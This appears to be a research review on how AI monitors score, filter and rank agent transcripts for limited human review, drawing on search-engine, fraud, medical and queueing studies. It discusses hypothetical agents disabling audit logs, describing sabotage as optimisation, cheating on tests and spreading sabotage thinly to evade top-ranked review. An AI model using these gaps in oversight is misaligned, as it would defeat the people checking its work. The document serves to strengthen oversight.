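# How ranking and top-k presentation shape what human overseers of AI check

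## How AI monitors decide what people read

In AI monitoring, one AI model checks the work of another. AI developers now hand much of their programming and research to AI agents, which work through tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each run produces a transcript, a record of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. A monitor is an AI model that reads transcripts and scores how suspicious they are. If the score is high enough, the monitor flags the transcript as possibly needing human attention. A human reviewer reads the flagged transcripts and decides what to do about them.

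*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, explains that developers monitor agents because they fear a misaligned model, one with goals they did not intend, could use its access inside the company to do harm, for instance by sabotaging research into the risks of AI. They want a person to find out if that happens. The monitoring that GovAI describes is offline, meaning that the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted and cannot stop the action. Government evaluators use similar tools. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes how it used them to find agents cheating on its tests.

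*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several other bodies, calls reading every transcript impractical for large datasets and suggests using automated scanners to surface cases for people to sort through. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50.

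### One transcript on its way to a reviewer

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a nightly data job. The agent finds that the job spends half its time writing an audit log, switches the log off, and reports that the job now runs twice as fast. This may have been a thoughtless shortcut or something worse, so somebody should probably look at it.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a typical scoring scheme. The monitor scores the agent's behaviour from 1 to 10 at successive points in the transcript and raises a flag the first time a score reaches the cut-off. Each score is usually the average of several readings by the same model. If the cut-off is 7, for example, a score of 8.4 for the step that disables the log is high enough to flag the transcript.

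A flagged transcript does not go straight to a person. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to describe a generic developer's pipeline, without claiming that any one company runs exactly this arrangement. A second AI stage filters the first monitor's flags and summarises what remains. A small human team then examines a minority of these cases and can escalate them. If a transcript was flagged because it shows logs being switched off, the filter could well drop it as a likely false alarm, since engineers often switch off logs for ordinary reasons. No person would then know about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore treats the filters as something outside evaluators should examine separately from the escalation queue and the log of how reviewers handled past flags.

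A transcript selected for review reaches the reviewer as a summary. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic built to catch customers misusing a model that can operate a computer. An AI model compresses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a few hundred. It then combines these summaries into an overall summary of the customer's activity and adds a harm label that determines which overall summaries go to people. Reviewers began with the overall summary. They opened the interactions it cited, and a random sample of others, only if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation. Human raters judged 96% of the single-interaction summaries accurate enough to decide about harm, and 98% complete enough. Those figures are good, but they may not hold for summaries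 of an agent's own actions, because an agent that disables an audit log might describe the change as an optimisation.

A summary that repeats the agent's wording could lead a reviewer to close the case without looking further. A reviewer who closes a case without following the alert's advice is overriding the alert, rightly or wrongly.

### A thousand transcripts

Base rate, precision and recall help describe how well such a pipeline works. If the agents produce 1,000 transcripts in a day and 10 are truly bad, the base rate, or the share of all transcripts that are truly bad, is 1%. Suppose the monitor flags the 40 transcripts that score 7 or more, and 8 of them are truly bad. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are truly bad, which is 8 in 40, or 20%. Recall is the share of truly bad transcripts that the monitor flags, which is 8 in 10, or 80%.

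However, the reviewers have a review budget of only 20 transcripts a day. They read the 20 with the highest scores and find 6 of the 10 bad ones, so recall within budget, the share of bad transcripts that somebody reads, is 60%. Of the four they miss, two are flagged and still in the review queue, where a reviewer with spare time might find them. The other two scored below 7, and reviewers can't tell them apart from the 958 harmless transcripts that also did. Only a random audit, in which people read transcripts chosen by chance rather than by score, might find those two.

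A good monitor can still have low precision if it returns more items than there are relevant ones to find. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook chapter on search engines, gives the example of a collection with only 8 relevant documents, where even a perfect system that returns 20 results has a precision of 40%. In the example above, the highest possible precision for a list of 20 is 50%.

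The base rate matters even more. If the agents behave better, so that only 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, the same monitor still flags about 3% of the harmless transcripts. That produces about 32 false alarms for each bad transcript, which the monitor has an 80% chance of catching. Precision falls from 20% to about 2%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues warn against reading much into precision on a benchmark, a standard test set. In one part of their own benchmark, 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful, a proportion no developer would expect to see in practice.

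### Cut-offs and top-k lists

A cut-off is a fixed score, and every item that reaches it goes forward. A top-k list holds the k highest-scored items, whatever their scores. The two can select nearly the same transcripts on an ordinary day, but their selections differ when the traffic changes, as in these three invented days with the same monitor.

| Day | Transcripts to read with a cut-off of 7 | Transcripts to read with a top-20 list | Lowest score on the top-20 list |
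|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 6 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 20 | 8.1 |
| Busy | 120 | 20 | 9.2 |

A top-20 list fixes how many transcripts reviewers read, so the score a transcript needs to be read changes from day to day. The transcript with the disabled log, which scored 8.4, makes the list on the ordinary day and misses it on the busy one. On the quiet day, reviewers using the list spend most of their time on transcripts that the monitor scored as fairly innocent. A cut-off keeps the required score constant but lets the workload vary. On the busy day it sends 120 transcripts to people who can read only 20, and which 20 they read then depends on something else, often just the order of the queue.

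Real systems blur the distinction between score cut-offs and top-k selection. Pramod and colleagues point out that developers usually set the cut-off by review capacity rather than a precision target, so that the expected number of false alarms fits the people available. Banks often review a share of card transactions for fraud. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), the alert budget is the top k percent of transactions by score, with k between 0.1 and 5, so the workload grows on busy days and the score needed for review also changes. In some designs, people never see the highest-scoring cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two cut-offs, with automatic decisions at both ends and human review for the uncertain cases in between. Lowering the bottom cut-off sends more doubtful low-scoring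 cases to people.

Monitors can also give many transcripts the same score, because a ten-point scale has few possible values. In one monitor design that Pramod and colleagues tried, about a quarter of the harmless transcripts in one set received the maximum score, so any cut-off that flagged anything would flag all of those too. If 250 transcripts have identical scores, a top-20 list drawn from them has to be filled by some other rule, such as time of arrival, and the ranking gives the reviewer no information about which transcripts are more suspicious.

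### Where presentation can act

Selection and presentation can affect whether an item enters the queue, its position there, the label or summary shown with it, and how many other items surround it.

An item that never enters the review queue has no chance of being read. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) call this item-selection bias in *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, a paper on search engines. Even the choice of search terms can cause it. When Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often AI agents refused parts of a security test, they first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but models phrased their refusals in many other ways, so anyone who read only the matches would have underestimated how often models refused. Whether something enters the queue also depends on what counts as one item. Sumers and colleagues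 give the example of a customer who asks a model to click a button on a website. A single request looks like software testing, and only the whole series shows whether the customer is running a click farm to defraud advertisers.

An item's position in the queue can affect how much attention it gets or whether it is chosen, even if its content stays the same. This is called a position effect. Search users are less likely to examine results lower down, and if a list is long enough, nobody reaches the end, so the items there are effectively excluded.

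Reviewers form expectations before they start reading if they see a label or summary, such as a score of 9.2, a harm category, or the sentence "the agent improved the job's logging". A high rank can have the same effect. Oosterhuis and de Rijke describe a "trust bias" in which users tend to perceive top results as relevant, even when they are not, because they trust the search engine.

A reviewer with 6 flagged transcripts and a reviewer with 120 may treat the same transcript differently, particularly if nearly all the others have turned out to be harmless. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond appropriately to alerts less often as the number of alerts, or the share that are false alarms, grows.

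Changing a monitor's cut-off can affect human review in several ways at once. Raising it from 7 to 8 keeps some transcripts out of the queue, which shortens the queue and probably increases the share of bad items in it. If reviewers then catch more, they may have become more careful because the queue is shorter, or more suspicious because a larger share of it is bad. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations, so experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed are especially useful here.

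### Looking and judging

A bad transcript can escape a reviewer who never opens it. It can also escape a reviewer who reads it and decides that it is fine. Oosterhuis and de Rijke build this difference into a model of clicks on search results, and the same arithmetic fits a review queue:

P(action) = P(read | place) × P(judged bad | read, place, content)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that reviewers act on 72% of bad transcripts at the top of a queue and 36% at place 20. They may open 80% of transcripts at the top and 40% at place 20, and recognise 90% of the bad ones they open in both places. Or they may open 80% in both places, but recognise 90% of the bad ones at the top and only 45% at place 20, because a low rank makes them expect nothing wrong. Both explanations produce the same record of actions, but they call for different remedies. Shuffling the queue can help if reviewers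 neglect the lower places, while hiding the rank might help if it sways their judgement. Oosterhuis and de Rijke cite click data from email and file search services, where a model in which rank affected both examination and judgement described behaviour better than one with position alone. These results may not carry over fully to transcript review, because a click is a quick guess about an unopened result and a reviewer's verdict is more considered.

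*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a study by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, who recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The clinicians had looked at most of the nodules they missed. In about 30% of the misses, their eyes never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, their eyes rested on it briefly. In the remaining 45%, they looked at it for a long time or repeatedly but still did not report it.

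Those proportions vary between tasks, so we should not expect the same 30, 25 and 45 percent split from people reading AI transcripts. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of work on three-dimensional scans, cites a lung screening study in which wrong decisions made up a relatively small share of the errors. It also cites a study of virtual colon examinations in which hardly any errors came from not looking.

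Asking reviewers what they looked at would not reliably show what they had read. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve spots where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else might have looked. Software can record that a reviewer opened a transcript, but that is weak evidence that the reviewer noticed a particular line, such as one where the agent disabled the log.

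### Why the evidence comes from elsewhere

Developers could plant known bad transcripts in the stream and check whether they reach and alert a reviewer. This would show a good deal about how much selection, order, labels and queue size change which transcripts people read, and what people conclude about them, when the transcripts themselves stay the same. OpenAI and Anthropic already construct such transcripts to test their monitors. According to GovAI, however, Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag them but not how many get through the later filters to reach a person. GovAI asks developers to publish that share, and also the share that reviewers then escalate.

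Other fields have faced the same shortage of attention for much longer. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses data from a payments company that handles roughly 200,000 transactions a day and whose investigators can check 100 cards a day. The formal problem is also old. *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (2021) shows that picking the k best cases for investigators is equivalent to maximising precision at k, the share of relevant items among a search engine's first k results. Search engines can reorder the same results for different users and log what each one clicks. Hospitals can compare a reading with what later tests found, and inspectorates can compare a list of high-risk sites with the sites their inspectors chose to visit.

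Reviewing AI transcripts differs from searching the web in ways that affect every comparison between the two. Someone searching the web can usually stop at the first good answer, and missing a page does little harm. A reviewer is looking for something rare in long transcripts, and the system that produced them may be trying to look harmless.

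## What a limited review budget leaves unread: calculations and models

Simple arithmetic can show how much a small review budget leaves unread. Suppose that a developer's agents produce a million transcripts a week, of which 100 are bad, and that a monitor flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers read 50 transcripts a week, about as many as Pistillo and colleagues report for Anthropic. For simplicity, assume that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they open.

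### Fifty readings from a million transcripts

The monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. That makes 10,089 flags, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are bad. If reviewers draw 50 flags at random, they can expect to find about 0.45 bad transcripts (50 × 90 / 10,089). They would find none in roughly two weeks out of three.

Reading the 50 highest-scoring transcripts works far better, but the size of the improvement depends on how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that the scores of harmless and bad transcripts each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread. The calculation then takes three steps, with scores measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless transcripts.

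1. A normal curve has 1% of its area above 2.33, so the monitor's cut-off is at 2.33.
2. For 90% of the bad transcripts to score above the cut-off, their average has to be 1.28 higher, at about 3.6.
3. Exactly 50 transcripts score above 4.12. About 19 of them are harmless, or 0.002% of all harmless transcripts, and about 31 are bad.

The monitor's recall is 90%, but recall within budget is only 31%. Of the 69 bad transcripts that nobody reads, the monitor flagged 59. More reading helps less and less:

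| Transcripts read, highest scores first | Bad transcripts found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 31 |
| 100 | 40 |
| 200 | 50 |
| 460 | 60 |
| 10,089 (every flag) | 90 |

Now suppose that half of the bad transcripts are quieter, perhaps because the agent spread its sabotage over many small changes. The 50 loud ones still score 3.6 on average, but the 50 quiet ones score only 2. The monitor flags 45 of the loud ones and about 19 of the quiet ones. The top 50 contains about 17 loud ones and 1 quiet one, and the rest are harmless. A quiet transcript is therefore less than half as likely as a loud one to be flagged, and about one fifteenth as likely to be read. To find half of the quiet ones, reviewers would have to read about 22,800 transcripts, more than twice as many as the monitor flags.

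### What the normal assumption hides

Recall and the false alarm rate describe how many transcripts score above the cut-off, but not their order, and the top 50 depends entirely on that order. The bell curve used to estimate the order is a guess.

Other guesses fit the same monitor equally well. If the bad transcripts' scores are twice as spread out, with 90% of them still above the cut-off, nearly all of the top 50 are bad. If instead 100 of the harmless transcripts are authorised security tests, which the monitor scores at about 5 on average, the false alarm rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.01%, but the tests take about 44 of the 50 places and reviewers find only 6 bad transcripts.

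Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, make the same assumption about software that flags urgent brain scans. They take the average share of sick patients flagged and the average share of healthy patients passed over, and draw a curve of possible settings through that one point. That seems reasonable for settings near the measured one, but a setting that picks only the top 50 of a million is far from it.

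A developer would need a very large sample of harmless traffic to replace the guess with a count. One part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has 583 harmless transcripts. If harmless scores are normally distributed, the expected number of these scoring above 4.12 is about 0.01, so a test of that size could not show which harmless transcripts would take top places from bad ones.

### Why the highest scores are usually too high

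A transcript may score highly because it is suspicious or because the monitor, by chance, scored it too high. Both are usually true of the transcripts at the very top, so their scores overstate how suspicious they are. Economists call this the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated it most.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the average overstatement when one evaluator scores N items and picks the highest:

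overstatement = √(V × (1 − λ)) × m

V is the variance of the error in a score. The reliability, λ, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items. The last term, m, is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, which grows with N. Suppose a monitor scores 20 transcripts, for which m is 1.87, with a typical error of one point. If the transcripts are all equally suspicious, λ is zero and the top score is on average 1.87 points too high. If half of the variation in scores is real, the top score is still 1.3 points too high on average.

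When the monitor is equally accurate on every transcript, overrating does not change which ones are best to read, but a reviewer who sees a score of 9.2 should expect the transcript to be milder than a 9.2. In the million-transcript example, a transcript that barely makes the top 50 outscores all but about 20 of the harmless ones, yet it still has a 70% chance of being harmless.

Unequal accuracy does more damage, because the items with the noisiest scores tend to land at both ends of a ranking. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 equally innocent transcripts, and its typical error is one point for 900 of them and two points for the other 100, perhaps because those are very long. About 8 of the 1,000 will score more than three points too high, and about 7 of those will be from the group of 100. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on the kind of transcript the monitor scores least accurately,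 while a bad transcript of the same kind could just as easily land near the bottom.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) examines the same bias in randomised experiments that compare several options. In its simulations, the overstatement was largest when samples were small, measurements were noisy and the options were nearly equal in value. When one option was clearly best, the bias was small, and correcting for it often made the estimate worse.

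Averaging several readings of each transcript, as many monitors do, reduces chance error but cannot remove a bias that all the readings share. Arbuzov calculates that a panel of twelve evaluators with closely correlated biases (a correlation of 0.9) has 29% of the chance error of a single evaluator, but removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Repeated readings by one model probably remove even less bias, because a model that underrates changes to log files will tend to do so in every reading.

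### Near-ties and ties at the cut

Small errors decide which items get the last places on a list. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to figures Arbuzov cites, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. Two runs of one monitor would probably agree more than two committees. A developer could easily check by running the monitor twice and counting how many of the top 50 items change.

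Tied scores discard any information the monitor had about which of the tied transcripts are more suspicious. Suppose the monitor in the example gives the same top score to the 460 most suspicious transcripts, 60 of which are bad. Reviewers who read 50 of these at random would find 6 or 7 bad ones on average, compared with 31 if the same monitor had given finer scores. The developer could avoid choosing among the tied transcripts only by having reviewers read all 460, about nine times as many, or none.

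The tie-breaking rule then strongly affects which tied transcripts get read. If reviewers take them in order of arrival and the week's budget runs out on Monday, nobody reads a tied transcript from Thursday. A random draw gives each tied transcript about an 11% chance of being read. Averaging several readings would also break the ties, though some of the new order would be noise.

Fixed cut-offs have a different weakness, which appears when all the scores shift together, as they might after an update to the monitor. Arbuzov models 10 places and 100 candidates whose average quality drifts unnoticed. Taking the top 10 captures 96% of the quality that a perfect selector would get, however large the drift. A fixed cut-off captures between 64% and 85%, mostly because it leaves places unfilled. Taking the top 10 loses this advantage if a weak pool ought to yield fewer choices, as in a week when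 the agents did almost nothing wrong.

### Moving one case forward delays another

Many review systems use scores to decide which cases people read first. Suppose three transcripts are waiting and each takes 10 minutes to read. They wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes, or 30 in total. If the reviewer moves the last one to the front, it waits 0 minutes and the other two wait 10 and 20, so the total is still 30.

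Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved a general version. The groups' average waits, each multiplied by the work that group brings (its arrival rate times its average reading time), add up to the same total whatever order the cases are read in. If all cases take equally long on average, the average wait over all cases is therefore fixed too.

Lecture notes by Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, give formulas for the separate waits. Take a single reviewer who needs 10 minutes per case on average, with reading times that vary widely (an exponential distribution), and who is busy 80% of the time. A new case has to wait 8 minutes on average just for the reviewer to finish the case in hand. The waits then depend on how many cases the monitor moves to the front:

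| Share of cases with priority | Average wait with priority | Average wait without priority | Average wait over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 20% | 10 minutes | 48 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 50% | 13 minutes | 67 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 111 minutes | 40 minutes |

Prioritizing cases is still worthwhile if it puts the ones that matter first. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate how much patients benefit when an AI system sorts their scans. A sick patient's expected wait is the priority wait multiplied by the chance that the system catches the illness, plus the ordinary wait multiplied by the chance that it misses it. In the 20% row, a monitor with 90% recall would cut the average wait for a bad transcript from 40 minutes to about 13. The 10% of bad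 transcripts it misses would wait 48 minutes, longer than with no monitor.

Cases that no monitor looks for also go to the back of the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue of brain scans with three emergencies: a blocked artery and two kinds of bleeding. AI systems looked for the blockage and one kind of bleeding, and patients with the other kind waited much longer than they would have without any AI. False alarms add to the delays. In a simpler simulation, with one system looking for blockages, patients with bleeding waited less than 15 minutes extra at the setting that helped blockage patients most. At a setting with many more false alarms, they waited about 50 minutes extra, and blockage patients benefited less. A monitor built to find sabotage could delay the discovery of data theft in the same way.

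*On Kleinrock's Theorem* sets out the conditions for Kleinrock's law: no available reviewer may sit idle while a case waits, the order of review must not affect arrival or service times, and no one may interrupt a case once it has started. Reviewers may well break the second condition by reading high-ranked cases more slowly. The finite waits in the table also require that reviewers can keep up. Virtamo notes that if cases arrive faster than people can read them, the low-priority queues grow without bound. In the million-transcript example, 10,089 flags arrive for every 50 readings, so nearly all of the flags rank too low for anyone ever to read them.

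### When the monitor learns only from what people read

Reviewers' verdicts are useful for testing a monitor and training the next one, but they exist only for the transcripts reviewers opened. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, and the released defendants are not a random sample.

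In the example with quiet and loud transcripts, a week of reading gives verdicts on 17 loud bad transcripts and 1 quiet one. A monitor trained on those verdicts will learn a lot about loud misbehaviour but almost nothing about quiet misbehaviour. If the developer also treats every unread transcript as harmless, 33 loud and 49 quiet bad transcripts enter the training data with the wrong label. Unread transcripts also limit testing. In the original example, 31 of the 50 reviewed transcripts were bad, so the developer can calculate a precision of 62% but cannot tell from those verdicts that another 69 bad transcripts exist.

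*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Lenient judges release more people and so reveal more outcomes. Researchers can start with the people a lenient judge released, let an algorithm detain the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and then compare how often the people each released failed to appear in court. A developer with one monitor and one cut-off has no equivalent of the lenient judge. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, comments on new statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for the problem, and says the core difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system people want to improve.

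Repeated retraining can make a small difference grow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study software that sends police to places where past records show crime. They model it as an urn holding red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball, the police go to that neighbourhood, and if they discover a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Each added ball makes the police more likely to return to that neighbourhood and record more crime there.

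In Ensign and colleagues' model of policing, if a visit has a 10% chance of finding crime in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the police eventually spend all their time in the second. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting weights given to each neighbourhood. This happens even though the police in the model record crime accurately wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with drug-crime figures from Oakland. The busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of the visits, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

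A monitor could drift in a similar way if its developer retrains it on reviewers' findings. Suppose reviewers find problems in 11% of the flagged transcripts about test code and 10% of those about data pipelines. If each month's findings determine what reviewers read the next month, transcripts about data pipelines could gradually disappear from the queue, even though their problem rate is nearly as high. It is uncertain how far this applies to real monitors, since a developer may retrain on constructed examples instead of reviewers' verdicts.

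Ensign and colleagues propose discounting the crimes that police discover in places they visit often. If police go to one neighbourhood on 90% of days and another on the remaining days, the software keeps 10% of the crimes they discover in the first and 90% of those in the second. Two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate then add equally to the record. In the simulations, this brought the split between neighbourhoods close to the true one, though the results stayed noisy with the commercial policing software PredPol. The correction works only if every place gets some visits. A strict top-50 list gives most transcripts no chance of being read, which is one reason to add random audits.

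A long queue also slows learning. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a social platform where an algorithm decides which posts go to human moderators. The algorithm learns only from verdicts on the posts it sends, and each verdict arrives only after the post has waited in the queue. The proposed algorithm therefore balances mistakes from learning on a skewed sample, harm from posts nobody reviews, and delay from sending moderators too many posts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes the same delay for AI models that can pass questions to busy experts.

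### A reviewer who tires

The calculations so far assume a reviewer who never misses anything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models one whose judgement gets worse with each extra case. An AI agent proposes actions such as deleting files or deploying code. A guard, which does the monitor's job here, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 before it happens. The agent may carry out low-scoring actions at once, and the rest go to a person for approval.

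Turan tested the guard on 125 mostly difficult actions and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. The guard's scores separated these poorly from the safe ones. To let no dangerous action through unchecked, it had to send nearly all the safe actions to the reviewer as well. The result then depends heavily on how good the reviewer is, which the model sets by a formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

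Here n is the number of cases the reviewer has handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases, catches 80% of dangerous actions by the 35th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied how many actions the guard sent for review:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
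|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything was less safe than sending about two thirds. The test had no human participants, and Turan chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to anyone's behaviour. Turan calls the finding a modelling result that a human study should follow up. The formula assumes that reliability falls with load, so the table is not evidence that it does. That evidence has to come from measurements of fatigue, such as the records of hospital alerts.

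A different fatigue curve would change the numbers. Turan's idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which simulated experts classifying images. These experts warm up before they tire. In one version, their accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after a twentieth of the session, and then falls in an S-shaped curve towards 70%. They never get nearly as bad as Turan's reviewer, so sending them too many cases would do less harm.

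The order of the cases matters even more than the curve. In Turan's model, extra cases do harm because some of them come before a dangerous action and use up the reviewer's attention. This is realistic when an agent has to wait for approval and cases arrive one at a time, but reviewers of finished transcripts can start with the highest scores. Under the same formula, adding lower-scoring cases to the end of their list would not affect the earlier judgements, and a tired reviewer who catches 20% of the bad cases there is still better than no reviewer. The model therefore gives no reason to shorten a ranked queue, unless the extra reading also leaves people tired the next day or the length of the list makes them hurry from the start.

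## Experiments that change the order of a list

Most of the calculations so far assume that a transcript's place in the list does not affect how a reviewer treats it. Records of ordinary use cannot test that assumption, because if people usually choose the first item on a ranked list, its place may have swayed them or it may be the best item. An experimenter has to move the same item to another place and see what changes. Most experiments of this kind involve people searching the web, shopping or choosing music.

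### Swapping and reversing search results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked students at Cornell University to answer ten questions using Google while a camera tracked their eyes. Five questions asked for a particular website, such as a statistician's homepage, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The first phase kept Google's own order and produced usable recordings from 29 students. They looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. They mostly read downwards. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and the first in 74%. About half the time, they did not look at the result just below the one they clicked.

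The extra clicks on the first result could mean that students trusted Google's order, or that Google had put the better result first. To find out, Joachims and colleagues recruited another 22 students and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. One group saw Google's order, a second saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected a change. Separate judges compared how promising the results' descriptions looked.

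The table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges preferred one of them.

| Order shown | Place of the better result | Clicked only the better result | Clicked only the worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 2 | 5 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 7 | 10 |

Across both groups, students chose the better result 34 times out of 36 when it came first, but only 9 times out of 24 when it came second. When the judges rated the two results equally, students chose the first 20 times out of 24. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), a longer account of the experiment, gives a probability of 0.003 that chance alone would produce a difference this large in either group. The test treats every page as independent, but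 each student contributed several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that probability suggests.

Students who got the reversed list partly compensated by looking further down, and the average position of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But they clicked less often and chose less relevant results, which averaged 2.45 on the judges' ranking (where 1 is best), compared with 2.10 for students who saw the normal order. Joachims and colleagues concluded that people judge a result partly against its neighbours. A reviewer working through a queue might therefore notice a mildly suspicious transcript among harmless ones but overlook it among worse ones.

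*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) also reports that students favoured high-ranked results even when their descriptions were less relevant, and that students given a degraded list looked harder but still did worse. All five people who wrote the 2005 paper also worked on this one, and it uses the same three orders and the same number of tasks. It probably draws on much the same data, so it adds little independent support.

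### Moving the right answer down the page

Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, measured looking and choosing separately. They gave 18 people twelve search tasks with preset queries, six to find a website and six to find a fact. Each results page contained one right result, placed first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth. The table converts their percentages back into numbers of people out of 18.

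| Place of the right result | Website: looked at it | Website: clicked on it | Fact: looked at it | Fact: clicked on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When people were looking for a fact, 17 looked at the right result in both first and second place, but 16 clicked on it when it came first and only 6 when it came second. A failure to look cannot explain this drop, and people's eyes often lingered on the right result before they clicked on something else. When it came eighth, most people never saw it. Position therefore affected both whether people looked and what they did after looking, which are the two factors in the equation for a reviewer's action.

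Rank mattered less when people were searching for a particular website, provided they saw the right result. Of the 16 people who saw the right site in second place, 15 clicked on it, probably because its name or address identified it. A reviewer may likewise depend less on rank when a summary contains something unmistakable, such as a stolen password, than when it describes an ambiguous change to a log.

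Guan and Cutrell suspect that people trusted the search engine over their own judgement. Participants strongly agreed that they expected to find what they wanted in the top five results. Another explanation is that a wrong click takes only a few seconds to undo. A searcher who can return to the list may as well try the first result before the second, even if the second looks a little better. Reviewers are less likely to go back after closing a case, so clicks may exaggerate how much rank would affect their verdicts.

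### A weaker effect ten years later

*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeated the experiment with swapped and reversed lists with 25 German students in 2016. Students who got the reversed list spent an average of 38 seconds on the results page, compared with 17 seconds for those who got Google's order. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when it appeared first, 55% when it appeared second and 50% when it appeared tenth.

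The best result lost less than half of its first clicks when it was moved to the bottom of the page. In a statistical model of all the results, position was a better predictor than relevance of where students looked. Relevance was a much better predictor of what they clicked, though position still had a clear effect on clicks.

The results may differ from Cornell's because most of the German students were studying library science or related subjects and could have learned how to search. Schultheiß and colleagues also suggest that people in general had become better at searching.

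The way relevance was rated may also have contributed. Outside judges rated the results in the Cornell study, while each student in the German study rated them just after finishing the task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an improvement because the students' ratings show what the searcher wanted. However, a student who had just found the answer behind a link would probably rate that link as relevant, even if they had clicked it because of its position in the list. This would strengthen the connection between relevance and clicks.

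### Two models of reading down a list

Researchers have developed several mathematical models of how place affects clicks. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, set out the two main ones. In the examination model, someone clicks on an item if they look at it and find it relevant:

P(click on item u at place p) = α(u) × β(p)

Here α(u) is the item's appeal, the chance that a person who looks at it will click on it. β(p) is the chance that a person looks at place p, and it depends only on p. This simplifies the equation for a reviewer's action by assuming that place has no effect on judgement.

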